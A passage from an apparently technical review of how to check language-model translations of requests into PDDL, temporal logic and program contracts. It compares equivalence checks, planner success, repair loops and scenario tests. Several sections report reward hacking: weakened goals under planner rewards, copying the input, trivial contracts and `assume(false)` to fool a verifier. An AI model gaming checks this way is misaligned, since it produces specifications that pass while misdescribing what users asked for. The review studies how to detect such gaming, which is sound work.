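The equivalence check is also flawed, because it accepts the upside-down tower. Object nodes have no names, and all three blocks start on the table, so swapping A and C leaves the initial graph unchanged. The swap also turns `(on B A) (on C B)` into `(on B C) (on A B)`, which is the short goal. The two problems are therefore equivalent under the definition, but someone who asked for A on B and B on C would get the wrong tower.

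This kind of false acceptance can happen only when objects are interchangeable in the initial state. If B had started on C, with A alone on the table, no swap would preserve the initial state, and the program would reject the upside-down tower. A stricter version could require objects to keep their names whenever both files use the same ones. The comparison Rosa and colleagues use first pairs objects by name but tries other pairings if that fails, so it would also accept the upside-down tower.

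Some requests leave the choice of objects open. If the request is "make a tower of height three", any order of blocks is correct, but the reference has to list one. For such tasks, Zuo and colleagues run the program in a second mode, which treats the objects in the goal as placeholders. It compares the two initial graphs and the two goal graphs separately, so objects can be paired differently in each comparison.

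The two modes can give different verdicts when the blocks are distinguishable in the initial state. Suppose again that B starts on C and the reference goal is A on B on C. A generated goal of C on B on A passes in placeholder mode but fails when identity counts. When all the blocks start on the table, the modes give the same verdict, because any pairing of the blocks preserves the initial state.

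The type of task determines which mode Planetarium uses. Turning a stack upside down, for example, requires object identity because the goal depends on where each block started.

### Why each domain needs its own rules

A general program could complete a goal without special rules by using a planner to check, for each fact, whether any reachable state satisfies the goal but lacks that fact. If no such state exists, the program would add the fact to the goal. It would have to solve a separate planning problem for every fact, and deciding whether a STRIPS problem has a plan is PSPACE-complete. Proving that no plan exists can be especially slow because the planner may have to exhaust the search space.

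Hand-written rules avoid this search. Zuo and colleagues report an average of 12 milliseconds per comparison on a laptop running comparisons in parallel batches. At that rate, checking one output for every problem in the dataset would take about half an hour. For large problems, equivalence checking can therefore be faster than testing planner success, because it doesn't have to find a plan.

The cost is in human effort, because someone has to work out the rules for each domain and make sure that none is missing. The Blocks World rules depend on how blocks stack and would be useless in Gripper, a domain in which a robot carries balls between rooms. Zuo and colleagues give three rules for Gripper:

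- If the goal places every ball in a room, any gripper it doesn't mention must be free.
- If there is only one room and the goal describes every gripper, any ball it doesn't mention must be in that room.
- If there is only one room, the robot must be in it.

A missing rule can leave two equivalent goals with different completed forms, which leads to false rejections. A wrong rule can make different goals look the same.

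As worded, the first Gripper rule seems to miss a case. Suppose there are two balls and two grippers, and the goal puts one ball in the left gripper and the other in a room. The right gripper must be free, but the rule doesn't apply because one ball is not in a room. If the program follows the wording exactly, it will reject a correct goal that omits `(free right)`. The released code may well handle this case, but such gaps can easily arise even in a domain with three actions.

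Rosa and colleagues could use the equivalence check only in the three domains that Planetarium supports. In other domains they used structural matching, which allows renaming and reordering but doesn't complete the goals. In one run on 60 Planetarium problems, the equivalence check accepted all the final files that Claude Opus 4.7 produced, while structural matching accepted 76.7% and rejected 14 files that described the right problem.

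### The benchmark and its scores

The published dataset contains 145,918 pairs, each with an English description and a reference problem file. They cover Blocks World, Gripper and Floor Tile, in which robots paint tiles on a grid. Zuo and colleagues wrote templates for 25 configurations, such as "all blocks in one tower", and combined them into 73 tasks. A program then generated individual problems from the templates, so each description and its reference come from the same source.

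The initial state and the goal can each be described explicitly or abstractly, which gives four combinations. An explicit goal lists facts one by one ("b3 should be on b2"), while an abstract goal describes the result as a whole ("invert each individual stack of blocks"). The problems also vary in size, and 55% of the Blocks World references in the first version of the dataset contained between 41 and 60 facts.

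Zuo and colleagues simplified Floor Tile by removing, among other things, the facts about which tiles are clear, because those facts restrict the robots' paths. This probably also made planner success a weaker test, since a wrong problem has fewer ways to be unsolvable.

The test set consists of Blocks World and Gripper configurations that the researchers kept out of the training data, along with all of Floor Tile. Holding back whole configurations matters because a small model in the first version did extremely well on most tasks of kinds that it had seen in training. In the main test, each model received a description and the domain file and wrote a problem file. Zuo and colleagues then recorded three nested results:

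- *Parseable*: a parser can find a valid problem somewhere in the output and the program can turn it into a graph. Explanations around the file don't count against the model.
- *Solvable*: the file is parseable and a planner finds a plan that VAL confirms.
- *Correct*: the file is solvable and equivalent to the reference.

Averaged over the three domains, 96.1% of GPT-4o's outputs were parseable, 94.4% were solvable and 24.8% were correct. Gemma 2 27B, an open model, had the best result, with 34.2% correct after fine-tuning on the training set.

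At GPT-4o's rates, 944 of 1,000 outputs would be solvable and 248 would be correct, so only 26% of the solvable outputs would be correct. The other 696 solvable outputs would pass the planner test despite being wrong, out of 752 wrong outputs in total (f ≈ 0.93). The parser would already catch 39 of the 56 wrong outputs that fail the planner test, so running the planner would catch only 17 more.

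The first version of the paper reported different figures for GPT-4o, on 132,037 pairs from Blocks World and Gripper alone.

| | First version | Published version |
|---|---|---|
| Parseable | 87.6% | 96.1% |
| Solvable | 82.2% | 94.4% |
| Correct | 35.1% | 24.8% |
| Correct among solvable | 43% | 26% |
| Wrong outputs that passed the planner test | 73% | 93% |

Planner success rose by 12 points between the two versions, while correctness fell by 10. GPT-4o did not necessarily get worse, because both the tasks and the domains had changed. The figures show that the false-acceptance rate depends on the tasks as well as the metric, so the 93% figure may not apply to another benchmark.

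The scores are also old, since the models date from 2024 and Zuo and colleagues presented the published version at a conference in April 2025. *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a survey from August 2026, still gives 24.8% to 34.2% as the semantic correctness of PDDL written by language models. That range combines scores from GPT-4o without extra training and the fine-tuned Gemma 2. The newer GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 scored between 93% and 100% on the samples that Rosa and colleagues took from Planetarium.

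### What counted as wrong

Many of the outputs that failed the equivalence check mistakenly assigned types to objects, which did not necessarily affect their meaning. A PDDL domain file can declare types, and the problem file can then assign one to each object, as in `A B C - block`. Planetarium's domain files for Blocks World and Gripper have no types, but the models kept adding them. Zuo and colleagues found that accuracy rose greatly when they ignored type declarations. They attribute the added types to training data, since other versions of these domains, especially Gripper, often use types.

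GPT-4o's planner-success rate was so high that most of these files must have counted as solvable. They failed at the final step, apparently because a node for an object of type `block` doesn't match a node without a type.

There is a reasonable case for failing translations that don't fit the domain file, since the model was given that file. A strict planner may also reject a file that uses an undeclared type, leaving the user without a plan.

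If every object is a block, adding `- block` gives no new information about the problem. *Provably Complete Generalized Planning with LLMs* (2026) notes that replacing each type with a one-argument predicate converts a typed domain into an equivalent untyped one. Untyped Gripper works this way, with facts such as `(ball ball1)` in the initial state. A file that includes these facts and also adds types has the right content in a form that doesn't suit the domain. A file that *replaces* the facts with types has a real error, because its initial state lacks facts that the actions need.

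The 24.8% score therefore depends on both whether the file fits the given domain and whether it describes the requested problem, so it probably understates how often GPT-4o interpreted the request correctly.

The estimate of how well GPT-4o translates depends heavily on how one treats types, but the finding that planner success misses most errors does not. Suppose that ignoring types doubled GPT-4o's accuracy to about 50%, and that all the newly correct files had already counted as solvable. Planner success would still accept (94.4 − 50) / (100 − 50) ≈ 89% of the wrong outputs. Even at an accuracy of 70%, it would accept 81% of them.

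### Running the plan in a reference problem

Planetarium covers only STRIPS problems in three domains, and extending it to another domain requires new rules. A test that is easier to extend runs the plan for the generated problem in a reference version of the task. *PDDLCoder* (2026) introduces such a benchmark, NL-pddlgym, with 711 problems in 23 domains. Each problem comes with a simulated environment that executes the plan. The model writes both the domain and problem files and can choose its own predicates, so many encodings can be correct and its output does not have to match a particular one.

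For the tower, this test rejects the partial goal because the planner's two-action plan leaves B on the table instead of on C. But the result depends on the plan. If B had started on C, the same two actions would have completed the requested tower, and the partial goal would have passed.

A goal that is stricter than the request also passes. Suppose the request is only to put A on B, but the model writes the goal for the whole tower. If the rest of the file is right, every plan for that goal puts A on B, so the environment accepts the plan even though the robot also moves B, which nobody asked for.

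*From Solver Feedback to Faithful Plans* supplements this kind of replay with direct comparisons of the goals, objects and actions. Rosa and colleagues suggest testing whether plans transfer between the generated problem and the reference, or comparing whole sets of plans. Running the reference's plan in the generated problem would catch the overly strict goal, since putting A on B doesn't complete the tower. But when B starts on C, the same two-action plan achieves both the partial goal and the full one, so the plan passes in both directions. The person then gets the right tower, as long as the planner returns that plan and not a longer one that moves B off C.

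## Planner feedback as a target for repair and training

The models in Planetarium wrote each file once, without seeing the planner's output. Many newer systems send that output back to the model so it can repair a failed file, or use the output to train the model. Planner success is then a target as well as a measurement, so a high success rate is weaker evidence that the files are correct.

### How feedback weakens the metric

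Suppose a model translates the tower request into the contradictory goal `(on A B) (on B A)`. The planner finds no plan, so the system prompts the model for a repair. Replacing `(on B A)` with `(on B C)` gives the requested tower, while deleting it gives the partial goal, which leaves B on the table. Both edits make the problem solvable, and the planner's output doesn't show which is correct. The model still has the request in its prompt and may well choose correctly, but the loop stops after either edit.

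Retrying can inflate the score even if the feedback doesn't affect what the model writes. For example, a translator might be right 30% of the time, with a planner test that passes every correct file and half of the wrong ones. The system allows up to three independent attempts and keeps the first file that passes.

| | One attempt | Up to three attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful files | 30% | 44% |
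| Planner success | 65% | 96% |
| Wrong files that pass (f) | 50% | 92% |

The retries improve accuracy, but they raise the score about twice as much. The false-acceptance rate f goes up because the retries replace many wrong files that fail with wrong files that pass. Real loops probably do somewhat worse than this, since the requests that need a second attempt tend to be harder.

Selecting among several candidates has the same weakness. In *Beyond Solver Verdicts*, Singh, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) studied translations for an SMT solver, a program that searches for an interpretation satisfying a logical formula or shows that none exists. They point out that a score based only on the solver's verdict ties when a right and a wrong candidate get the same verdict, so it does no better than chance on such pairs.

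Reinforcement learning applies this pressure repeatedly. The model writes many outputs, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. If planner success is the only reward, a weakened goal gets the same reward as a faithful one, or a higher reward if the planner times out on the faithful one.

### A repair loop compared with references

Rosa and colleagues built a repair loop and compared its results with reference files that the loop never used. The loop accepted a problem file only if it met five conditions:

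- A parser could read it.
- It conformed to the domain file, with every object declared and every predicate used correctly.
- A planner found a plan.
- VAL confirmed the plan.
- An LLM critic judged the file faithful to the description.

GPT-4.1-mini wrote the files and acted as the critic. It had up to three attempts at each problem, and after a failure it received the error reports, the critic's objections and an instruction to fix them with as few changes as possible. The loop also stopped if the model returned the same file twice.

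Afterwards, Rosa and colleagues checked each file for a structural match with its reference, including any quantity to be minimised or maximised. The table shows the results before and after repair. Each run had 60 problems, apart from a few that timed out. In half of the runs, the prompt included one worked example from the same domain.

| Problems | Example | Accepted | Matched the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
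| Planetarium | no | 33.3% → 50.0% | 18.3% → 20.0% |
| Planetarium | yes | 51.7% → 58.3% | 40.0% → 41.7% |
| AutoPlanBench, same three domains | no | 64.9% → 77.2% | 84.2% → 84.2% |
| AutoPlanBench, same three domains | yes | 66.1% → 75.0% | 71.4% → 71.4% |
| AutoPlanBench, three other domains | no | 40.0% → 41.7% | 66.7% → 56.7% |
| AutoPlanBench, three other domains | yes | 48.3% → 48.3% | 71.7% → 65.0% |
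| Temporal and numeric | no | 35.0% → 50.0% | 0% → 0% |
| Temporal and numeric | yes | 56.7% → 73.3% | 3.4% → 6.7% |

The gap between the number of files accepted and the number that match their references is widest in temporal and numeric planning, where actions can take time and states can include quantities such as fuel. With an example in the prompt, the loop accepted 44 of the 60 files, but only 4 matched their references. Repair had increased the number of accepted files by ten and the number of matches by two.

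In the three other AutoPlanBench domains (depot, logistics and satellite), repair made the results worse. Without an example, the number of matching files fell from 40 to 34, while the number of accepted files rose by one. The loop never changes a file it has accepted, so every match it lost was a file that agreed with the reference but had failed one of the five conditions. After the first attempt, at least 16 of the 40 matching files had failed a condition.

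For the domains it covers, Planetarium's equivalence check measures correctness more fairly than acceptance alone. On the Planetarium problems without an example, repair raised the number of accepted files from 20 to 30 and the number of equivalent files from 11 to 16. So repair produced some real corrections, but at least 14 of the 30 accepted files still described a different problem.

Repair that relies on a planner without a critic shows a similar pattern. In *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had models revise their files until a planner could solve them, up to a fixed limit. They also measured overlap with the reference, which is the facts the two files share as a proportion of all the facts in either. Training GPT-OSS-20B on reference files lowered its planner success from 37.5% to 29.7% and its overlap from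 39.9% to 29.2%. Repair restored planner success to 37.6% but raised overlap only to 31.5%. For the other three models, repair changed both figures only slightly. Overlap is a crude measure, since dropping one goal fact from a long file barely changes it.

### Newer models and the strictness of the match

Rosa and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The loop now accepted nearly everything, while the match rate varied widely.

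| Model and problems | Accepted, no example | Matched, no example | Accepted, with example | Matched, with example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, three other classical domains | 100% | 66.7% | 100% | 98.3% |
| Opus 4.7, three other classical domains | 93.2% | 61.0% | 100% | 66.7% |
| GPT-5.5, temporal and numeric | 98.3% | 6.7% | 96.7% | 13.3% |
| Opus 4.7, temporal and numeric | 93.3% | 25.0% | 100% | 21.7% |

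Rosa and colleagues caution that not all of these mismatches are mistakes, and Opus 4.7's Planetarium files also showed this. In the classical results, a single example raised GPT-5.5's match rate from 66.7% to 98.3% while acceptance stayed at 100%, so many of the earlier mismatches were probably matters of convention that the example clarified, although it could also have cleared up real misunderstandings.

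In temporal and numeric planning, at least some of the mismatches are real errors. Every reference in that set includes a metric, a line that specifies what to minimise or maximise. A file without that line can never match, but it can easily pass the planner test, because any valid plan will do. A file with wrong starting values can pass too. If a model gives a rover too much energy, for example, the problem only becomes easier to solve. Rosa and colleagues list missing metrics and incomplete starting values among the main errors, but they don't report how many of the mismatches involve them. The gap between 73.3% and 6.7% is therefore an upper limit on the share of files that the loop accepted wrongly, and the true figure could be much lower.

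Even with the equivalence check, repair did not always improve the files. On Planetarium without an example, it raised GPT-5.5's accepted files from 57 to 59 out of 59, but its equivalent files stayed at 55. For Opus 4.7, both numbers rose from 58 to 60 out of 60.

### The critic's mistakes

Of the five conditions, only the critic compares the file with the request. It was also the judge in the hand check described earlier, which covered 24 of GPT-4.1-mini's files. It accepted half of them, including 3 unfaithful ones, and rejected 8 faithful ones. Its 13 correct verdicts were barely better than the 12 that tossing a coin would have produced on average.

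One of the three false acceptances involved a rover that had to collect a soil sample and report the result. The description also included the instruction to "minimize the recharge counter". The generated file set up the counter and the goal correctly but had no metric, so the planner could return a plan with needless recharges.

In one of the eight false rejections, the critic flagged a contradiction because a crate was `clear` and also rested on another crate. In this domain, `clear` means that nothing is on top of the crate, so both facts can be true, and the file matched the reference. In a repair loop, a verdict like this lowers the score and also prompts the model to change something that was already right. That may explain some of the matches that were lost during repair.

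The critic is also not independent of the planner. It sees the results of the automatic checks and is prompted to accept any file that passes them all, unless it can identify a concrete contradiction or omission. This should reduce false rejections, but it makes the critic more lenient with files that are solvable but wrong, the ones the planner misses. Rosa and colleagues did not audit the critic's verdicts on the newer models' files. The critic accepted at least 96% of the final files in each of those runs, including the temporal and numeric ones where few files matched.

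### Training on planner success

*From Solver Feedback to Faithful Plans* measures what happens when planner success becomes a training reward. The model, Qwen2.5-7B, wrote both the domain and the problem file for four domains: Blocks World, a version of it with disguised names called Mystery Blocks World, Logistics and Gripper. *From Solver Feedback to Faithful Plans* counts an output as a faithful success only if the planner solves it and a separate program confirms three things:

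- The goal is equivalent to the reference goal after renaming.
- The objects and their types match those in the original task.
- The actions have the right preconditions and effects, and the plan works under the reference version of the actions.

Drift is the share of solvable outputs that fail this check. Training did not use the program. The last column below gives f, which can be calculated from the other figures if every output that isn't a faithful success counts as wrong.

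| Method | Planner success | Faithful success | Drift | f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM+P with GPT-4o | 35.5% | 28.3% | 20.4% | 10% |
| LLM+P with Qwen2.5-7B, up to six attempts | 34.8% | 27.1% | 22.1% | 11% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, prompted to repair its files | 49.8% | 37.5% | 24.7% | 20% |
| Training on planner success alone | 39.8% | 25.6% | 35.7% | 19% |
| Full system without its Judge | 44.1% | 29.4% | 33.3% | 21% |
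| Full system | 70.8% | 66.3% | 6.4% | 13% |

Repair through prompting raised both planner success and faithful success, but it also nearly doubled f, roughly as the arithmetic of retries predicts. Training on planner success alone produced more passing outputs but fewer faithful ones than either version of LLM+P, so measuring only planner success would have shown an improvement.

The trained model had lower faithful success than LLM+P using GPT-4o in Blocks World (51% versus 75%) and Mystery Blocks World (9% versus 26%), but higher in Logistics (22% versus 12%) and Gripper (20% versus 0%). Training on the planner's verdict therefore improved on the baseline only in the two domains where the baseline was weakest.

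Weakened goals were the most common kind of drift after this training, making up 38.4% of the unfaithful solvable outputs. They occurred in about 5.5 of every 100 tasks, compared with 2.2 for LLM+P with GPT-4o and fewer than 1 for the full system. Distorted actions were harder to remove, occurring in about 2.5 of every 100 tasks with LLM+P and 2.1 with the full system.

### What reduced the drift

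The full system uses one model in three roles. An Actor writes the files, an Editor repairs them up to five times using the planner's error messages, and a Judge gives each file a score between 0 and 1. The Actor's reward is 1 if its first version passes and 0 if not, plus 0.3 times the Judge's score. The Editor's reward is 1 for a final version that passes, minus 0.1 for each repair.

With the Judge, drift fell from 33.3% to 6.4%. The reason is not obvious, because the Judge was trained only to predict whether the planner would succeed. A perfect Judge would give every solvable file the same score and so could not discourage weakened goals. The actual Judge gave solvable but unfaithful files an average of 0.48 and faithful ones 0.76, perhaps because the unfaithful files looked more like files that fail. But at a weight of 0.3, this difference changes the reward by only about 0.08, which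 is a small incentive for such a large drop in drift.

The paper also argues that sharing parameters among the roles makes it harder for the Actor to exploit its reward, since most changes to the Actor also affect the Judge and the Editor. But those two roles are also trained on planner success, so it isn't clear why sharing parameters with them would make the model more faithful.

On Mystery Blocks World, one table lists a 0% success rate for the Actor and Editor without the Judge, while another lists 13% faithful success for the system without its Judge. Faithful success cannot exceed success, so either the setups differed or one figure is wrong. The checking program may also reject unusual but valid ways of writing the actions, which would overstate drift. The full system clearly did best in these tests, but the evidence that the Judge was responsible is weaker.

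### Rewards that use the request or a reference

A reward can also use the request directly. *FormaRL* (2025), which trains models to translate mathematics into a formal language, combines a syntax check with an LLM check of whether the translation is consistent with the original. Removing either check led to severe reward hacking, in which the model earned reward without doing the task. Without the syntax check, it learned to copy the original wording into its answer, which is consistent with the problem but not a translation.

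Another option is to use references during training. In *Re:Form*, Yan, Che and colleagues (2025) trained models to write contracts for existing Dafny programs. When they rewarded contracts that the verifier could prove, the pass rate rose while contract quality kept falling. The models left out conditions that were hard to prove and wrote trivial ones. For the procedure that removes the front element of an array, for example, a model could write only `c.Length == a.Length - 1`. That is true and easy to prove, but it doesn't specify which elements remain.

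Yan and colleagues then added a reward for contracts at least as strong as the reference. The new precondition had to allow every input that the reference allows, and for those inputs the new postcondition had to imply the reference's. The length condition fails this test because it does not imply `c[..] == a[1..]`. The extra reward stopped the decline in quality but slightly lowered the pass rate. But the references came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so a weak contract could still earn the reward if its reference was no stronger.

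Singh and colleagues trained a 27-billion-parameter model to predict, from the request and the translation alone, whether a translation is equivalent to its reference. They produced the training labels by checking equivalence with the SMT solver Z3. On 950 translations, the model scored a randomly chosen equivalent translation above a randomly chosen non-equivalent one 96.1% of the time. In a complete question-answering system, the scorer added only about two percentage points of accuracy. Voting among five translations added another 9.3, and together they raised accuracy from 65.5% to 76.8%.

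The scorer also learned to follow the references even where other readers might disagree with them. Singh and colleagues asked a panel of language models whether each translation in a contested set captured what the request meant. The scorer predicted equivalence to the reference better than an ordinary LLM judge did (0.907 against 0.654, where 0.5 is chance), but it was worse at predicting the panel's majority view (0.679 against 0.778).

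## Running a specification on test scenarios

A scenario test checks a specification against individual behaviours, whereas solvers, planners and judges give one verdict on the whole specification. The tester collects behaviours that someone has labelled acceptable or unacceptable under the request, then checks whether the specification classifies them the same way. The behaviours are traces for an LTL formula, plans for a planning domain, and inputs and outputs for a contract. The specification passes only if it classifies every behaviour correctly.

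This method requires only judgements about examples, which are usually easier to make than a reference specification. Running the tests also takes little computation, because a program can evaluate an LTL formula on a finite trace with one pass through the states for each operator. Most of the effort goes into collecting and labelling the behaviours. If the labels are right and the specification uses names that the tests can interpret, a faithful specification always passes (s = 1), so the score can only overstate accuracy, by an amount that depends on which behaviours the tester chose.

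### Acceptable and unacceptable behaviours

For the request "visit a, then b", a trace with a followed by b exposes formulas that are too strict, such as `G(not a)`, but cannot expose formulas that are too weak. The formula `true` accepts every trace, and `F a and F b` accepts every trace that the ordered formula accepts, so both pass every test that uses an acceptable trace. Only an unacceptable trace, such as b followed by a, can reveal that `F a and F b` does not enforce the order. A test set containing only unacceptable traces cannot expose formulas that are too strict, since even `false` passes by rejecting every trace.

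*Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* (English, Walker and colleagues, 2025) introduced VLTL-Bench, a benchmark with one trace of each kind for every formula. Its sentences come from 43 templates, filled with details from three settings. In one experiment, the translator NL2TL wrote formulas with placeholders for the basic statements, and a GPT model then matched the placeholders to conditions in the setting. The table shows how often the resulting formulas gave the right verdict.

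| Setting | Good trace | Bad trace | Both traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search and rescue | 75.0% | 79.4% | 54.4% |
| Traffic lights | 80.2% | 80.6% | 60.8% |
| Warehouse | 71.4% | 74.8% | 46.2% |

A benchmark with only good traces would have reported scores 19 to 25 points higher. No formula failed both tests, because in each row the first two percentages add up to exactly 100 more than the third. Every failing formula therefore either accepted both traces or rejected both. The likely cause is grounding. NL2TL got the logical structure right every time in these settings, so the errors came from matching placeholders to the wrong conditions. A condition that appears in neither trace is false throughout both, so a formula that uses it often gives the same result on both.

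When English and colleagues compared the formulas with the references directly, they got almost the same accuracy (54.4%, 60.1% and 46.2%), so two traces were enough to catch nearly all these errors. Two traces may be much worse at catching errors of order. If the bad trace for "visit a, then b" is one in which the robot never reaches b, a formula that requires both visits in any order passes both tests.

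### How often random traces reveal an error

A tester who has a reference can also generate traces at random and use the reference to label them. Suppose each trace has ten steps, and at every step a and b are each true with probability 1/2, independently. The 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 possible traces are then equally likely. The formulas `F(a and F b)` and `F a and F b` disagree only when the robot visits both places and its last visit to b comes before its first visit to a.

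To count these traces, let i be the step at which a is first true. In the i − 1 steps before it, a is false and b must be true at least once, which allows 2^(i−1) − 1 combinations. From step i onward b is false, and in the 10 − i steps after it a can be true or false, which allows 2^(10−i) combinations. Multiplying the two and adding up over i from 1 to 10 gives

10 × 2⁹ − (2¹⁰ − 1) = 5,120 − 1,023 = 4,097

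The formulas therefore disagree on 0.39% of traces. The probability that 100 random traces all miss the difference is (1 − 0.0039)¹⁰⁰, or about 68%. A tester would need 766 traces for a 95% chance of finding it.

The disagreement is rare because a and b are each true about five times in a typical ten-step trace, so nearly every trace satisfies both formulas. The ordered formula rejects only 6,144 of the million or so traces, and a random sample of 100 contains fewer than one rejected trace on average. The unordered formula wrongly accepts 4,097 of those 6,144, so a tester who draws only from the rejected traces has a two in three chance of finding the error on the first draw.

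Shorter traces also make the difference between these formulas easier to detect. With three steps, the formulas disagree on 5 of 64 traces, so 100 random traces would miss the difference only about 0.03% of the time. With twenty steps, they disagree on about one trace in 117,000, so 100 random traces would almost always miss it.

### Distinguishing traces

The two-step trace "b, then a" reveals the error. It is a distinguishing trace, which satisfies one of two formulas but not the other. A program can compute such a trace by searching automata built from the formulas, so finding one doesn't depend on luck.

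Distinguishing traces are also useful when there is no reference and a person has to choose among several candidate formulas. Mendoza, Mavridou and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Requirements Formalization*, describe an earlier system, LTLTalk, that takes the two likeliest candidates, Φ₁ and Φ₂, and asks a model checker for a trace satisfying

(Φ₁ and not Φ₂) or (not Φ₁ and Φ₂)

The user says whether the trace is acceptable, and the answer eliminates at least one candidate. With n candidates, narrowing them to one can take up to n − 1 questions.

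The paper's own system, ARTEMIS, tries to eliminate half of the remaining candidates with each question. If a trace satisfies p of the candidates and violates q, a "no" from the user eliminates p and a "yes" eliminates q, so ARTEMIS looks for the trace with the largest min(p, q). For the phrase "shall latch an autopilot pullup", one of the paper's examples, a language model proposed nine readings that differ in when the pull-up must happen. ARTEMIS reached the right one in three questions, where LTLTalk could have needed eight.

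An answer does not always halve the set of candidates. If no trace satisfies more than one candidate, a "no" eliminates only one. Traces with many variables are also hard for people to judge, so ARTEMIS splits a requirement into parts and asks about each one. On average, its traces had 3.3 variables and about three steps.

Mendoza and colleagues tested both systems on 218 requirements from fields such as aviation, robotics and medical ventilators. LTLTalk needed up to 93 traces for a single requirement, while ARTEMIS needed at most 11. Generating the traces took ARTEMIS 19 seconds on average but about 41 minutes in the worst case.

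In this experiment, a program simulated the user by checking each trace against an expert's formula, so the results show how many questions a user would face but not how often a real user would answer wrongly. The researchers also added the experts' formulas to the candidates. On its own, the language model failed to produce an acceptable formula within 1,000 attempts for 14% of the requirements. In those cases, without the experts' formulas, the questions would still have led to a formula, but a wrong one, because every distinguishing trace leaves at least one candidate in place.

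### Exchanging plans between two domains

Plans can serve as test scenarios when a model writes the domain file. In *Large Language Models as Planning Domain Generators*, Oswald, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) had language models write one PDDL action at a time from an English description. They replaced the original action in the domain with the generated one, then generated plans for the same problems in both versions. A validator checked whether each version's plans worked in the other. Oswald and colleagues call a domain that passes in both directions heuristically equivalent.

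Truly equivalent domains always pass, so a failure proves that the domains differ. A pass proves less, because it covers only the plans and problems in the test. In the tower example, suppose the model's version of the stacking action doesn't delete `(clear B)` when the robot puts A on B. Two four-action plans now lead to the requested tower:

1. Pick up B, stack it on C, pick up A, stack it on B.
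2. Pick up A, stack it on B, pick up B, stack it on C.

The second plan lifts B while A rests on it, which is legal only in the faulty domain. If the planner returns only the first plan, the exchange does not reveal the fault. Oswald and colleagues used a planner that can return several plans for each problem, which makes missing such a fault less likely.

The best model they tested, LLaMA with 70 billion parameters, shows how scores fall as the tests become stricter:

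| Test | Actions that passed |
|---|---|
| A parser could read the action | 99.6% |
| The action also fitted the domain's names and types | 92.6% |
| The planner also found plans | 50.1% |
| The plans also worked in both directions | 28.8% |

Planner success is a stronger test here than in Planetarium, because a faulty action often makes problems unsolvable. Even so, more than two-fifths of the actions that allowed planning failed the exchange test. The models are from 2023, so the scores are weak evidence about current models. Oswald and colleagues also mention a syntactic companion to this test, action reconstruction error, which applies only to actions that parse.

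### Correct and broken programs

For program contracts, broken programs are a convenient source of unacceptable behaviour. Endres, Fakhoury and colleagues (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Transform Natural Language Intent into Formal Method Postconditions?*, had language models write postconditions for 164 Python problems. Each problem had a correct program and, on average, 775 tests. A postcondition counted as correct if it held for the correct program's output on every test input. The postcondition `true` meets that standard, so they added a second measure, bug-completeness. If M is the set of broken programs for a problem, then

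bug-completeness = (number of programs in M that violate the postcondition on some test input) / (number of programs in M)

The broken programs came from GPT-3.5. It was asked for 200 solutions to each problem, and those that failed a test were kept. It was then asked for 200 more with deliberate mistakes. Keeping only one program for each distinct set of failed tests left a median of 55 broken programs per problem.

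GPT-4 wrote postconditions with two prompts, a default one and one that asked for something simple that captured only part of the program's behaviour.

| Prompt | Correct postconditions | Broken programs caught by a correct postcondition, on average | Postconditions that caught every broken program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 63% | 85% | 35.1% |
| Simple | 77% | 52% | 9.2% |

The simple prompt looks better on correct programs and much worse on broken ones. Many of its postconditions did little more than check the type of the result, for example that it was an integer. Postconditions with a type check caught 27% of the broken programs on average, while those that required part of the result to equal a particular expression caught 89%.

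The catch rate also depends on the source of the broken programs. Correct postconditions from the simple prompt caught 52% of all the broken programs but only 40% of those GPT-3.5 had written while trying to solve the problem. Deliberate mistakes were easier to catch, so a benchmark that relies on them will probably make postconditions look stronger than they are.

Another way to expose a weak contract is to search for a trivial program that satisfies it, like the one that meets the sorting contract by returning an empty list. *AlphaVerus* (2024) uses this kind of search in a system that translates verified programs from Dafny to Verus, a verifier for Rust. The system learns from its earlier translations, so one bad translation can lead to more. When the researchers removed the models that screened translations, the system increasingly wrote `assume(false)`, which makes the verifier assume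 a contradiction, from which it can prove anything. After they fixed that loophole, the system found others, including trivial specifications.

If the search finds a program that satisfies the contract while ignoring its input, the contract is too weak, unless the request really does have a trivial solution. A contract can still be wrong if the search finds no such program. The faulty contract from earlier, which requires removing the last element of an array instead of the first, would pass this check because no program that ignores its input can satisfy it.

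### Tests from programming contests

Programming contests provide difficult tests that people have already written. On the contest site Codeforces, participants can "hack" a rival's program by submitting an input they expect it to get wrong, even after the program has passed the official tests. *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) uses these hacks and the official tests to build a benchmark of 581 tasks. In each task, a model reads a contest problem and writes a precondition and a postcondition in Verus.

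The tests fall into four groups. The paper illustrates them with the problem of finding the first position of a number k in a sorted list, counting from 0, or returning −1 if k is absent. The last two rows of the table use the list from the first row.

| Kind of test | Example | Mistake that it catches |
|---|---|---|
| Valid input | 10, 20, 20, 20, 30 | the specification forbids repeated numbers |
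| Invalid input | 3, 2, 3 | the specification doesn't require a sorted list |
| Correct output | −1 for k = 24 | the specification doesn't allow "not found" |
| Wrong output | 3 for k = 20 | the specification allows any position of k, not just the first |

Hacks contribute to all four groups. If Codeforces rejected the hack as an invalid input, it becomes an invalid-input test. Otherwise it becomes a valid-input test, and the attacked program's output becomes a correct-output or wrong-output test, depending on how the site's checker judged it. Every task has at least five tests in each group. The median task has 97 valid inputs and 93 correct outputs, but only 12 invalid inputs and 29 wrong outputs.

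Verus conditions are written for a prover and do not normally run as programs. The evaluator first tries to prove that the specification accepts or rejects the test case. If it can prove neither, it compiles the specification into Rust and runs it on the case.

Models could spend up to $2.50 and 75 minutes on each task. They could try out their specifications on three sample tests, which included no invalid inputs or wrong outputs. The table compares the share of tasks on which each model passed all the tests of acceptable behaviour with the share on which it passed everything.

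| Model | Valid inputs and correct outputs only | All four groups |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.4% | 77.8% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 76.6% | 57.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.7% | 51.1% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 29.1% | 25.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 31.8% | 24.3% |
| GLM-5.1 | 24.8% | 21.5% |

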